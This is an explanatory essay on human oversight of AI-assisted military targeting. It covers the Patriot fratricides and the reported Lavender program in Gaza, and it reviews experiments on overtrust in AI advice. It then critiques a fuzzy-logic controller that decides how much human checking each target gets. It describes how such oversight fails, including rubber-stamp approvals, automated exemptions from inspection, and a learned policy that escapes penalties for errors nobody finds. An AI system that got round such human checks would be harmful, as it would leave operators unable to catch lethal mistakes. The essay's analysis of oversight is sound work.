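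The crew had completed their training, but the inquiry found that it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore their best check, but it was frightening because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar.

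Ten days later, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" but had not ordered them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

False alarms were likely to outnumber real missiles in this war. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. Even a tiny error rate would label some friendly aircraft as missiles, and a crew trained to believe the label had little chance of catching the mistake.

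### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Yuval Abraham's report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program had marked up to 37,000 people. They said that early in the war, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, and one described his own role as "a stamp of approval".

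The officers said those 20 seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. That check would catch any woman the program had marked. But the magazine reported that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, fighters' relatives and people who had been given a fighter's old phone. Most of these people were presumably men and would have passed the check.

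The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found the program right about 90 percent of the time. If that held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Reviewing the list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours. A hundred analysts splitting the list and working eight-hour days could have spent an hour on each name and finished in about 46 days.

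The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told *The Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

Researchers disagree about whether to believe reports on how Lavender was used. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, warn about over-reliance, citing reports that staff treated Lavender's output like a human decision. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

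That explanation doesn't rule out short reviews. If commanders accepted low confidence, more wrong names would have reached the reviewers, and the reviews would have mattered more. The military's statement describes what its rules required, while the officers gave their account of what people did, so both could be partly true. Records of how long each file was open and how many names the reviewers rejected could settle much of the dispute.

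### Experiments with bad advice

Psychologists have studied the problem by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. The largest military example is Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with either seven or ten seconds to view each partly hidden plane. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

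People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching was about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Trust in the AI's advice seems to have increased with some familiarity, then decreased as familiarity grew.

The differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake. In practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 planes out of five, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who barely does better than chance has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it too much.

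The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. When the advice came from AI, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid the planes better.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much larger effects in two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

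When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 percent and from 65 to 41 percent, respectively. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them errors could kill children. A plain machine that communicated through a text box was nearly as persuasive as a humanoid with facial expressions.

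The robot's random agreement also misled participants. When it agreed with them, those who kept their answer reported about 16 points more confidence on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An approver could make the same mistake by treating a matching recommendation as a second piece of evidence.

The setting was unusually favorable to the robot. Participants could not look at the evidence again and never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability well above their own. Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble real military identification and future studies should test people with relevant expertise. The result applies best to an approver who has only a confident label and a vague memory of a picture.

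*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, found more resistance when the advice was about ethics. Participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. But the study relied on people's written accounts of their reasons, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. A person may also distrust a computer's moral advice and still trust it to identify what is in a photograph.

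### Do trained officers do better?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for the military, since identifying airplanes is a job for fairly junior staff. In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

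Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behavior is sensible if the description of the testing is accurate.

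Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. This figure may be misleading. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, about as many as the design would produce if it counted every easier round with AI advice. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed.

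The study suggests that results from the public overstate how often trained officers would follow bad advice, at least on a short task. It can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent correct when practicing, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The surveys also took place three years apart, before and after chatbots became popular.

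A cadet answering a 12-minute survey is in a very different position from an officer near the end of a night shift who may have seen the software get the last 300 targets right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The survey also didn't test whether people notice something the software has failed to flag. The Patriot crews were professionals whose training had encouraged them to trust the machine.

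### The dispute in Congress

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They apparently spoke at the session listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but can't pass bills. The listed witnesses included Feldstein, who had called the time for review in Iran "exceedingly small", and staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but no serving officer.

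Defenders of the current system reply that people do more than click to approve. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven's engineers work beside its users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Defenders can also cite the Army officer's account in Global Security Review, which describes reviews by analysts and lawyers in the Iran campaign, and the West Point results, which suggest that trained people can resist bad advice.

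A person could make every decision and still catch no errors, so requiring a human decision wouldn't be enough to answer the witnesses' concerns. The Army officer's account would answer them if it describes the usual practice, but it's hard to reconcile with reports that staff ignored warnings about the school in Minab and that some trusted Maven too much. Staff could have challenged many recommendations and still approved the one for the school without question. The most useful evidence would be how many recommended targets people rejected and why.

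### Evidence before the recommendation

One remedy is to make reviewers look at the evidence and record a judgment before they see the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to think before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs get people to verify the output independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow.

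But participants in both the airplane and drone experiments gave an answer before they saw the advice, and many still changed it afterward. Recording a first judgment is therefore not enough if the reviewer can change it. A stricter rule would send every disagreement to another person. Suppose an analyst and a classifier each choose correctly between "launcher" and "not a launcher" 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18 percent of the objects. When they agree, they will be wrong only about 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for either alone.

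The experiments may also understate the problem for approvers who see the label first, as they would with a yellow box already drawn around the truck. Hiding the box until the analyst has answered would be easy for a single picture but impractical for a whole satellite image, where the software is mainly used to show people where to look.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would stop staff from treating agreement between two models as confirmation. But an old database entry is also a non-AI source, and the old entry was the problem at Minab. The second source has to be independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI.

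In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the armed services committees to ensure that approvers have enough time and information for genuine judgment. This is hard to write into a rule because the time needed depends on the target.

### Testing the approvers

Commands could slip false targets into the queue to measure how many errors their approvers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If an approver rejects 12 of 20 planted targets, the best estimate is that they catch 60 percent of similar errors, though with so few tests the true figure could easily be from about 40 to 80 percent. With 200 planted targets and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent.

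Planted targets may also keep people alert. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An approver whose software is rarely wrong faces the same difficulty. The planted targets have to resemble real mistakes, though, because an officer who spots every planted drilling rig may still approve a school whose label in the target data is ten years old. The software must also make it impossible for a planted target to reach a weapon, and staff must never dismiss a real warning as a test.

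Requiring two people to approve can help if they work separately. If each independently catches 60 percent of errors, together they will catch 84 percent. If the second officer sees the first one's signature and defers to it, the figure stays at 60, and each may relax because the other is checking. The *Vincennes* had a room full of people who could have corrected the altitude reports. A second reviewer would be more useful if they had different information and reported to a different superior.

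Refusal rates are the cheapest warning sign, because the software can count them automatically. Every error an approver catches is a refusal, so

share of errors caught ≤ refusal rate / error rate

If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and an approver refuses 0.5 percent of all recommendations, the approver catches at most a tenth of the errors. The share will be lower if some of the refused targets were genuine. To calculate this limit, a command needs an estimate of the error rate, which it could get by having a separate team investigate a random sample of recommendations in depth.

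A low refusal rate may mean that earlier checks removed nearly all the errors. A high rate can also mislead, because an officer who refused 5 percent of targets at random would catch only 5 percent of the errors. Commanders should therefore avoid setting a quota, which officers could meet by refusing a few unimportant targets. They could look instead for changes in the rate, such as an officer who refuses one target in 20 at the start of a shift and none after midnight.

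All these remedies take staff time, so a command may have to choose which targets to review carefully. Lowrance and colleagues would leave that choice to their controller, which they say would also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

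## The fuzzy-logic controller that sets the level of oversight

The War College controller is a small program that would run alongside the targeting software. For each object the software detects, the controller decides which steps a person must verify before the target can move to the next stage of the process. It doesn't pick targets or weapons and can't fire anything, and a person always gives final approval. Lowrance and colleagues published the design in June 2022 and left experiments for future work. Pfaff and colleagues developed it further in February 2023, after two years of watching the XVIII Airborne Corps try out targeting software in exercises.

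Both works compare the idea to driver-assistance systems, in which a car does much of the driving and a person takes over when the system's confidence drops. In targeting, a low-confidence target would not move to the next step until someone had checked it. That should be easier than taking over a moving car, because a doubtful detection can usually wait for an analyst, although a truck may drive off in the meantime.

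### What each level leaves to people

The controller assigns each target one of three levels of oversight. The 95 and 5 percent limits below are examples from Pfaff and colleagues, who would let the commander set them.

| Step | Maximum oversight | Moderate oversight | Minimum oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | A person verifies | A person verifies unless confidence is above 95% | Software |
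| Choosing the asset | A person verifies | Software | Software |
| Estimating unintended harm | A person verifies | A person verifies unless the risk is below 5% | Software |
| Final approval | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |

Maximum oversight still allows software to help with every step, but a person must verify each result. Under minimum oversight, the first person required to review the target is the officer who gives final approval. If that officer sees only a label and a recommended weapon, the strike can go ahead even though no one has studied the image.

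Other staff would supervise the automated steps, but Pfaff warns in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that people tend to watch software less closely when it is usually right. Detections with high confidence scores are the most likely to get minimum oversight, so these supervisors may also give them the least attention.

Moderate oversight has a different weakness, which is that its 5 percent limit applies to the chance of unintended harm regardless of how severe the harm would be. A strike with a 4 percent chance of killing 50 people (two expected deaths) would pass without inspection, while one with a 6 percent chance of killing one person (0.06 expected deaths) would not.

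### Categories with blurred edges

The controller's first input is the classifier's confidence score, from 0 to 100. A simple program might call any score above 66 "high" and anything lower "moderate", so it would treat scores of 65 and 67 differently even though they are nearly the same.

Fuzzy logic avoids this by letting a number belong partly to two categories. The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced these categories, called fuzzy sets, in 1965. Each number has a degree of membership in each set, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In one example from Lowrance and colleagues, a confidence score of 80 is 85 percent "high" and 15 percent "moderate".

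These memberships measure how well a word fits a score, in the opinion of whoever designed the sets. They are not probabilities. If a score of 80 is 85 percent "high", the score is already known, so the 85 percent is not the chance that it is high. Another designer could draw the sets differently and make 80 only half "high".

### The commander's knob

The other input is the commander's risk tolerance. Lowrance and colleagues considered letting commanders adjust the confidence thresholds directly, but thought it would be hard to relate an acceptable amount of risk to a number on a classifier's scale. They instead propose a knob that runs from low to high, like a dimmer switch.

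A commander would turn the setting down in a crowded city or when supporting a counterinsurgency, and might turn it up for a major battle in open country or to save troops about to be overrun. The setting would probably stay the same for some time, while the confidence score would change with every detection.

The knob is simple to turn, but it isn't clear what a setting of 33 means. It doesn't correspond to the share of strikes in which the commander accepts errors, and it doesn't specify who bears the risk. Two commanders who describe themselves as cautious might therefore choose different settings. One who worries most about friendly troops may turn the knob up, because faster strikes protect them, while one who worries most about civilians may turn it down.

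A single setting could also cover very different targets, such as a launcher in empty desert and another beside a farmhouse. If a commander raised the setting to save a surrounded platoon, someone would have to remember to lower it once the platoon was safe. Lowrance and colleagues don't propose a time limit for high settings, but engineers could easily add one.

### The nine rules

The controller combines the two inputs using if-then rules that people write in advance. Each input has three categories, so there are nine rules, one for each combination. Lowrance and colleagues show all nine in a heat map and state three in words: oversight is at its maximum if confidence and risk tolerance are both low, moderate if both are moderate, and at its minimum if both are high.

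The table below fills in the other six rules on the assumption that the two inputs count equally. Even then, four of the rules could reasonably have either of two outputs.

| AI confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Maximum | Moderate or maximum | Moderate |
| Moderate | Moderate or maximum | Moderate | Moderate or minimum |
| High | Moderate | Moderate or minimum | Minimum |

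The designer can make a flat table by choosing "moderate" for all four rules. Seven of the nine rules then give moderate oversight, and the controller responds weakly to changes in either input. Choosing "maximum" and "minimum" instead makes a steep table, in which each level of oversight appears three times and the controller responds more strongly.

### One truck at two settings

Suppose the software detects a truck and labels it a launcher with a confidence score of 66, while the commander's knob is at 33. Lowrance and colleagues use these numbers in their example. In their fuzzy sets, 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and 66 is half "moderate" and half "high".

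Each input belongs to two categories, so four rules apply at once. The controller multiplies the two memberships to find how strongly each rule applies, which in this case gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all four. It then converts the rules' answers into numbers, with 0 for minimum oversight, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum, and takes a weighted average:

output = sum of (strength × answer) / sum of strengths

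| Confidence and risk tolerance | Strength | Answer in the flat table | Answer in the steep table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate and moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High and low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High and moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An output below 0.25 means minimum oversight, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything else means moderate. The truck gets moderate oversight with either table. A person then has to check the identification, because 66 is well below the 95 percent limit.

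The two tables give the same average, but the average does not show how far apart the rules in the steep table are. One of those rules sets oversight at the maximum and another at the minimum, whereas all four rules in the flat table set it at a moderate level.

Now suppose the commander turns the knob to 66. The picture of the truck and its confidence score are the same as before, but risk tolerance is now half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules again apply with a strength of 0.25 each. The flat table gives

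(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

which still means moderate oversight. The steep table gives

(0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

which means minimum oversight. With the steep table, the truck can therefore reach final approval without anyone having checked the picture, even though a score of 66 would mean, if calibrated, about one chance in three that it isn't a launcher.

Oversight has fallen without any new evidence about the target. Lowrance and colleagues intend this, since the knob lets commanders accept more risk of error for speed. But an officer who sees "minimum oversight" on the screen could easily take it to mean that the software's confidence score for the truck is high. The display would be less misleading if it also showed that score and the position of the knob.

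### Who decides how much checking there is

Pfaff and colleagues argue that the controller improves accountability by making commanders responsible for the accuracy of their risk assessments. In the example, though, the commander's turn of the knob removed the check on the truck's identity only because the designer had written the steep table. With the flat table, the same turn would have left the check in place.

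The designer also chooses the shapes of the fuzzy sets and the limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the lower limit to 0.4 would give the truck minimum oversight with the flat table too, because 0.375 would then fall below it. A commander who has never seen these choices can't predict what the knob will do, and it would be unfair to hold that commander solely responsible for the result. Commanders could approve the rules as well as the knob setting, after seeing how both would have handled a set of past detections.

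### A threshold that moves

Lowrance and colleagues argue against using a fixed confidence threshold below which detections go to an analyst. If the threshold is too high, analysts get too many pictures to check, and if it is too low, more mistakes pass to the next step. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but a command could adjust the threshold to the commander's risk tolerance without using fuzzy logic.

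With only two inputs, the controller works like a confidence threshold that moves with the knob setting. At any given setting, a higher confidence score never leads to more oversight under either table, so there must be a score above which detections skip inspection. The next table gives that score for several settings, using the 95 percent limit for moderate oversight. The ranges where "low" blends into "moderate" (23 to 43) and "moderate" into "high" (56 to 76) are assumptions, but they match the example's half-and-half memberships at 33 and 66.

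| Knob setting | Flat table: no inspection above | Steep table: no inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 95 |
| 33 | 95 | 95 |
| 50 | 95 | 66 |
| 66 | 95 | 56 |
| 90 | 66 | 33 |

A launcher with a score of 84 would skip inspection at three of these five settings with the steep table, but at only one with the flat table. With the knob at 90, the steep table would also let a detection with a score of 34 skip inspection, although it is probably not a launcher. Few people could work this out from the nine rules, which each look reasonable, but a commander could see it immediately in a list of thresholds and object.

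Lowrance and colleagues prefer fuzzy logic partly because gradual transitions between categories make the controller's response smoother near a boundary. The average changes smoothly, but the controller then uses it to choose one of three levels, so the level of oversight still changes suddenly. With the steep table and the knob at 66, an analyst has to inspect a detection that scores 56 but not one that scores 57. Turning the knob from 33 to 34 lowers the score needed to skip inspection from 95 to 75. The flat table has a similar jump between knob settings of 66 and 67. Moderate oversight adds two more sharp limits, at 95 and 5 percent.

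A command could preserve the smoothness by using the average itself to decide how long an analyst spends on each picture or which picture to check next. Detections with averages of 0.24 and 0.26 would then get almost the same attention, whereas the current controller could exempt the first from inspection and require a person to check the second.

### More inputs and learned rules

The case for fuzzy logic is stronger when the controller has to combine several kinds of information. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that its inputs could also include the choice of weapon and the likelihood of harming civilians or friendly forces. A confidence threshold alone can't combine these factors. With fuzzy logic, officers can write rules about them in ordinary words and discuss whether the rules make sense.

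The two-input version needs this extra information because it uses confidence about what the target is to decide whether anyone must check the weapon and the surroundings. If the software identifies a launcher beside a farmhouse with 99 percent confidence, and the commander's risk tolerance is high, nobody has to examine the estimate of civilian harm before final approval. A launcher identified with low confidence in empty desert might get much more scrutiny.

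The conditions under which a sensor took an image could be another input. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a classifier that performs much worse on satellite images taken at too steep a slant. They suggest that a commander could decide in advance not to trust its identifications from such images, and that staff could then gather other evidence. The controller could apply this policy automatically by raising the level of oversight.

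But four inputs with three categories each would require 81 rules instead of nine, and averaging can weaken a rule that its designer meant to be strict. Suppose one rule requires maximum oversight whenever the expected harm is "high". If the harm estimate is half "high" and half "moderate", and the rules for moderate harm call for minimum oversight, the average is 0.5 and the target gets only moderate oversight. A command that wants a person to check every strike near a school should make that a separate requirement that no combination of confidence and risk tolerance can override.

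Lowrance and colleagues want the controller to use the AI's confidence at each stage of targeting, but it is also unclear what confidence would mean at some of the later stages. Engineers can test a classifier's scores against known answers, but Pfaff now argues that this works much less well for software that proposes plans. A plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the software's reasoning. A high confidence score for such a plan would be a weak reason to skip a human check.

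Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, could eventually replace the written rules. The program would learn how much oversight to require from whether people had needed to correct its past decisions. But people can only correct mistakes they find. If the program let 100 detections through without inspection and ten were wrong, it might receive no penalties for them and learn that skipping inspection was safe. Officers would also lose the main advantage of written rules, which is being able to read them. If people regularly inspected a random sample of the skipped detections, the penalties would be more accurate, but the learned policy would be no easier to understand.

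### Ranking threats in air defense

Military researchers had used fuzzy logic before, often to judge how dangerous an approaching aircraft or missile is. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, describes a simulated air defense system that rates a target's threat as low, medium or high based on its distance, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type and apparent intent. One rule assigns a low threat to a slow, distant, high-flying aircraft that seems to be on a reconnaissance mission. Another assigns a high threat to a fast, very lethal aircraft that is close, low and apparently about to strike.

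Das counts 1,215 possible rules for these inputs. Experts supply a small set of them, and the program fills in the rest by interpolation. It then allocates weapons according to the ranking.

Like the War College controller, Das's system multiplies memberships and takes a weighted average. It also has a setting similar to the commander's knob, called the conflict level, which runs from 0 in peacetime to 1 in full-scale war. This setting affects how the program assesses an aircraft's intent, so the program could rate the same aircraft as a greater threat only because someone had changed the setting.

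The two programs have different purposes, however. Das's program ranks threats so that the most dangerous gets a suitable weapon. The simulated system runs without human intervention, and it doesn't assess whether a person should check that an aircraft is really hostile. The War College controller decides only how much human checking each target gets. Success at ranking threats would therefore be poor evidence that fuzzy logic can allocate oversight well. Das's simulation is also a limited test of the ranking itself, because it gives the A-10, a subsonic attack aircraft, a speed of Mach 2.5.

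A threat ranking could still help a staff with too many detections to check. Analysts could inspect the most urgent targets first, checking a launcher preparing to fire before a parked fuel tanker. This would shorten the most dangerous delays without exempting any detection from inspection in advance, though the staff might still run out of time for those at the bottom of the list.

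## Whether the controller improves decisions or only speeds them up

The controller removes some checks, whereas checking the most urgent detections first only changes the order of the checks. Removing checks would improve decisions if a staff using the controller made fewer wrong strikes (strikes on something that isn't a legitimate target) at the same pace, or the same number at a higher pace, and in either case was no less able to stop a strike.

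Faster targeting can increase the number of wrong strikes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets in ten days and 50 of the strikes are wrong. If software lets it strike the same targets in five days with the same 50 errors, it has only saved time. If it then uses the other five days to strike another 1,000 targets at the same error rate, it will have made 100 wrong strikes in ten days.

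Pfaff and colleagues suggest judging success by whether targeting with AI does less harm than targeting by people alone. This test is too easy for the controller, because the software might do even better if people checked all its results. A fairer comparison is with a staff that has the same software and the same number of analysts but inspects every detection.

### The "false dilemma"

Lowrance and colleagues argue that checking everything treats AI as "an untrusted teammate" and is sometimes too slow. Pfaff and colleagues go further and call the choice between speed and meaningful human control a "false dilemma", because machines produce better output when people interact with them. They give the example of financial fraud, where criminals learn to evade each detection program, so analysts and fraud experts have to keep updating it.

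The example shows that human work improves software over weeks or months, but not that an analyst can inspect a picture of a truck without delaying the strike. The designers accept elsewhere that speed involves a trade-off. Lowrance and colleagues write that less supervision brings speed "at the cost of more risk", and in 2026 Pfaff described faster and better decisions as "often competing factors".

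A better argument for the claim is that analysts have limited time, and skipping easy pictures leaves more of it for hard ones. This could reduce errors without slowing anything down if high confidence scores go with few errors and analysts spend the saved time on harder cases. The designers also count on the approving officer to catch many of the remaining errors, and on commanders to set their risk tolerance well.

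### A thousand detections

An example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the software makes 1,000 detections. It is highly confident about 700, of which 3 percent (21) are wrong, and less confident about the other 300, of which 30 percent (90) are wrong. Suppose also that an analyst catches 60 percent of errors when spending one minute on each picture, and 80 percent when spending a little over three minutes.

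The table shows how many errors remain after the analysts' checks, and how many would remain if 8 percent of the high-confidence detections were wrong instead of 3 percent.

| What analysts check | Total time | Errors left if 3% are wrong | Errors left if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, for one minute each | 1,000 minutes | 44 | 58 |
| Only the 300, for over three minutes each | 1,000 minutes | 39 | 74 |
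| Only the 300, for one minute each | 300 minutes | 57 | 92 |

With 3 percent wrong, concentrating on the 300 doubtful detections would be a real improvement, because it leaves five fewer errors for the same amount of work. With 8 percent wrong, it leaves 16 more errors.

The extra time catches another 20 percent of the 90 errors in the small group, which is 18. Skipping the large group means missing 60 percent of the errors in it. If *p* is the share of the 700 that are wrong, the two policies are equal when

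0.6 × 700 × *p* = 18

which gives a *p* of about 4.3 percent. This break-even point also depends on how much the extra time helps. If analysts caught only 70 percent of errors in three minutes, it would fall to about 2.1 percent, and skipping the large group would be a mistake even in the 3 percent case.

In the table's last row, the command skips the 700 detections but doesn't give analysts more time for the rest, so the controller only makes the process faster. The work takes 700 fewer minutes than checking everything but leaves 13 more errors, or 34 in the 8 percent case.

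A command therefore has to know roughly how often its high-confidence detections are wrong. If it investigated 200 of them thoroughly, it would find about six errors on average if the error rate were 3 percent and 16 if it were 8 percent, a difference usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. One-minute checks would understate the error rate. If analysts caught 60 percent of errors, they would find a rate of 4.8 percent when the true rate was 8 percent, and the command might think it was close to breaking even.

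### How far to trust a confidence score

Engineers measure calibration by sorting a classifier's answers into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. They often summarize the result as the expected calibration error:

error = sum of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 90 percent but are right only 80 percent of the time, while the other half have an average confidence of 60 percent and are right 60 percent of the time. The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or five percentage points, but all of the overconfidence is in the high-confidence group, which the controller is most likely to exempt from inspection.

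In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that overconfidence is common in neural networks and that a simple correction often works well. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of pictures with known answers. The truck's raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave "launcher, 84 percent". With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "launcher" falls to 63 percent, but the ranking of the labels stays the same.

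The correction is reliable only for pictures like the ones engineers used to choose the temperature. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on increasingly distorted images and other unfamiliar data, and found that calibration got worse as the data changed, even when it had been good at the start. It worsened less for groups of separately trained networks, which supports Pfaff and colleagues' suggestion to run several models at once.

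Models often encounter unfamiliar data in war. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those models are years out of date, and the figures don't include how confident the models were. But even a much better model's training data can become less relevant when an enemy introduces new vehicles and camouflage.

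Pfaff and colleagues propose a way to check analysts' judgment in the field, where the correct identifications are not known. If the software's confidence is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the identifications it makes with 80 percent confidence will be wrong, so analysts should overturn about that share. A much higher or lower rate should be investigated.

The test takes little effort and is worth running, but it assumes that analysts catch every error. If they catch only 60 percent, they will overturn 12 percent of the identifications from a perfectly calibrated classifier, not the expected 20 percent. They will overturn 20 percent when about 33 percent are wrong, so a badly overconfident classifier would pass. The test also requires people to inspect the pictures, so once the controller lets most high-scoring detections through, staff can run it on those detections only if they keep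 inspecting a random sample.

The controller needs confidence scores that help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, and even perfectly calibrated scores may not do this. Suppose an area contains 90 tanks and ten artillery pieces, as in an example from Pfaff and colleagues. A program that labeled every vehicle "tank, 90 percent" would be right 90 percent of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated. But its scores would be useless to the controller because they would be the same for correct and wrong labels.

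Some errors don't affect a classifier's score. The same monograph includes a sample model card, a short description of what a classifier can and can't do. The hypothetical classifier on the card sorts tracked vehicles into six types and was trained on 15,000 pictures, none of which showed one adversary's newest tank. Its developers didn't train it to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, so it could correctly report "main battle tank, 97 percent" for a friendly tank, and the controller might reduce oversight because of the high score. The card requires a person to confirm or reject every identification, which would rule out minimum oversight for this classifier. An out-of-date database entry, like the one reported at Minab, wouldn't change the score either.

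### Where the saved time goes

A command could use the time the controller saves to check doubtful targets, but it could also use that time to strike more targets or do the same work with a smaller staff, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did in exercises. To reduce errors, it would have to reserve analysts' time for doubtful detections, for example by setting a minimum number of minutes for each one.

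Some of the saved time may also be lost waiting for final approval. Targets reach the approving officer gradually when analysts check all 1,000 detections, but if the controller exempts 700 from that check, those 700 can arrive almost at once. One officer would need nearly 12 hours to spend a minute on each. Spending ten seconds on each would take about two hours but leave little time to look at each picture.

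How well this officer checks the targets can change which policy is better. Suppose the officer catches half of the errors no analyst has looked at and a fifth of those an analyst has missed. In the 3 percent case, about 36 errors would remain if analysts had checked everything and 25 if they had checked only the doubtful group. Even in the 8 percent case, the figures would be 47 and 42, so fewer errors would remain with the controller.

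This is probably the best case for the design. But to catch half of the unchecked errors, the officer must examine the evidence, which takes time and moves much of the analysts' work to a more senior person. If the officer sees only a label and usually accepts it, as experiments on automation bias suggest some people would, the results will be close to those in the table.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that by the time a person makes the final decision, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few options. It proposes building human preferences, such as the commander's intent, into the software in advance. This would help with choices a commander can foresee, but it would make the quality of those instructions more important.

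### How commanders learn what risk to accept

Commanders have to learn how their past risk tolerance settings turned out in order to set them well. They will usually notice quickly when caution lets a launcher drive away or fire, but they may never learn that a strike killed the wrong people.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

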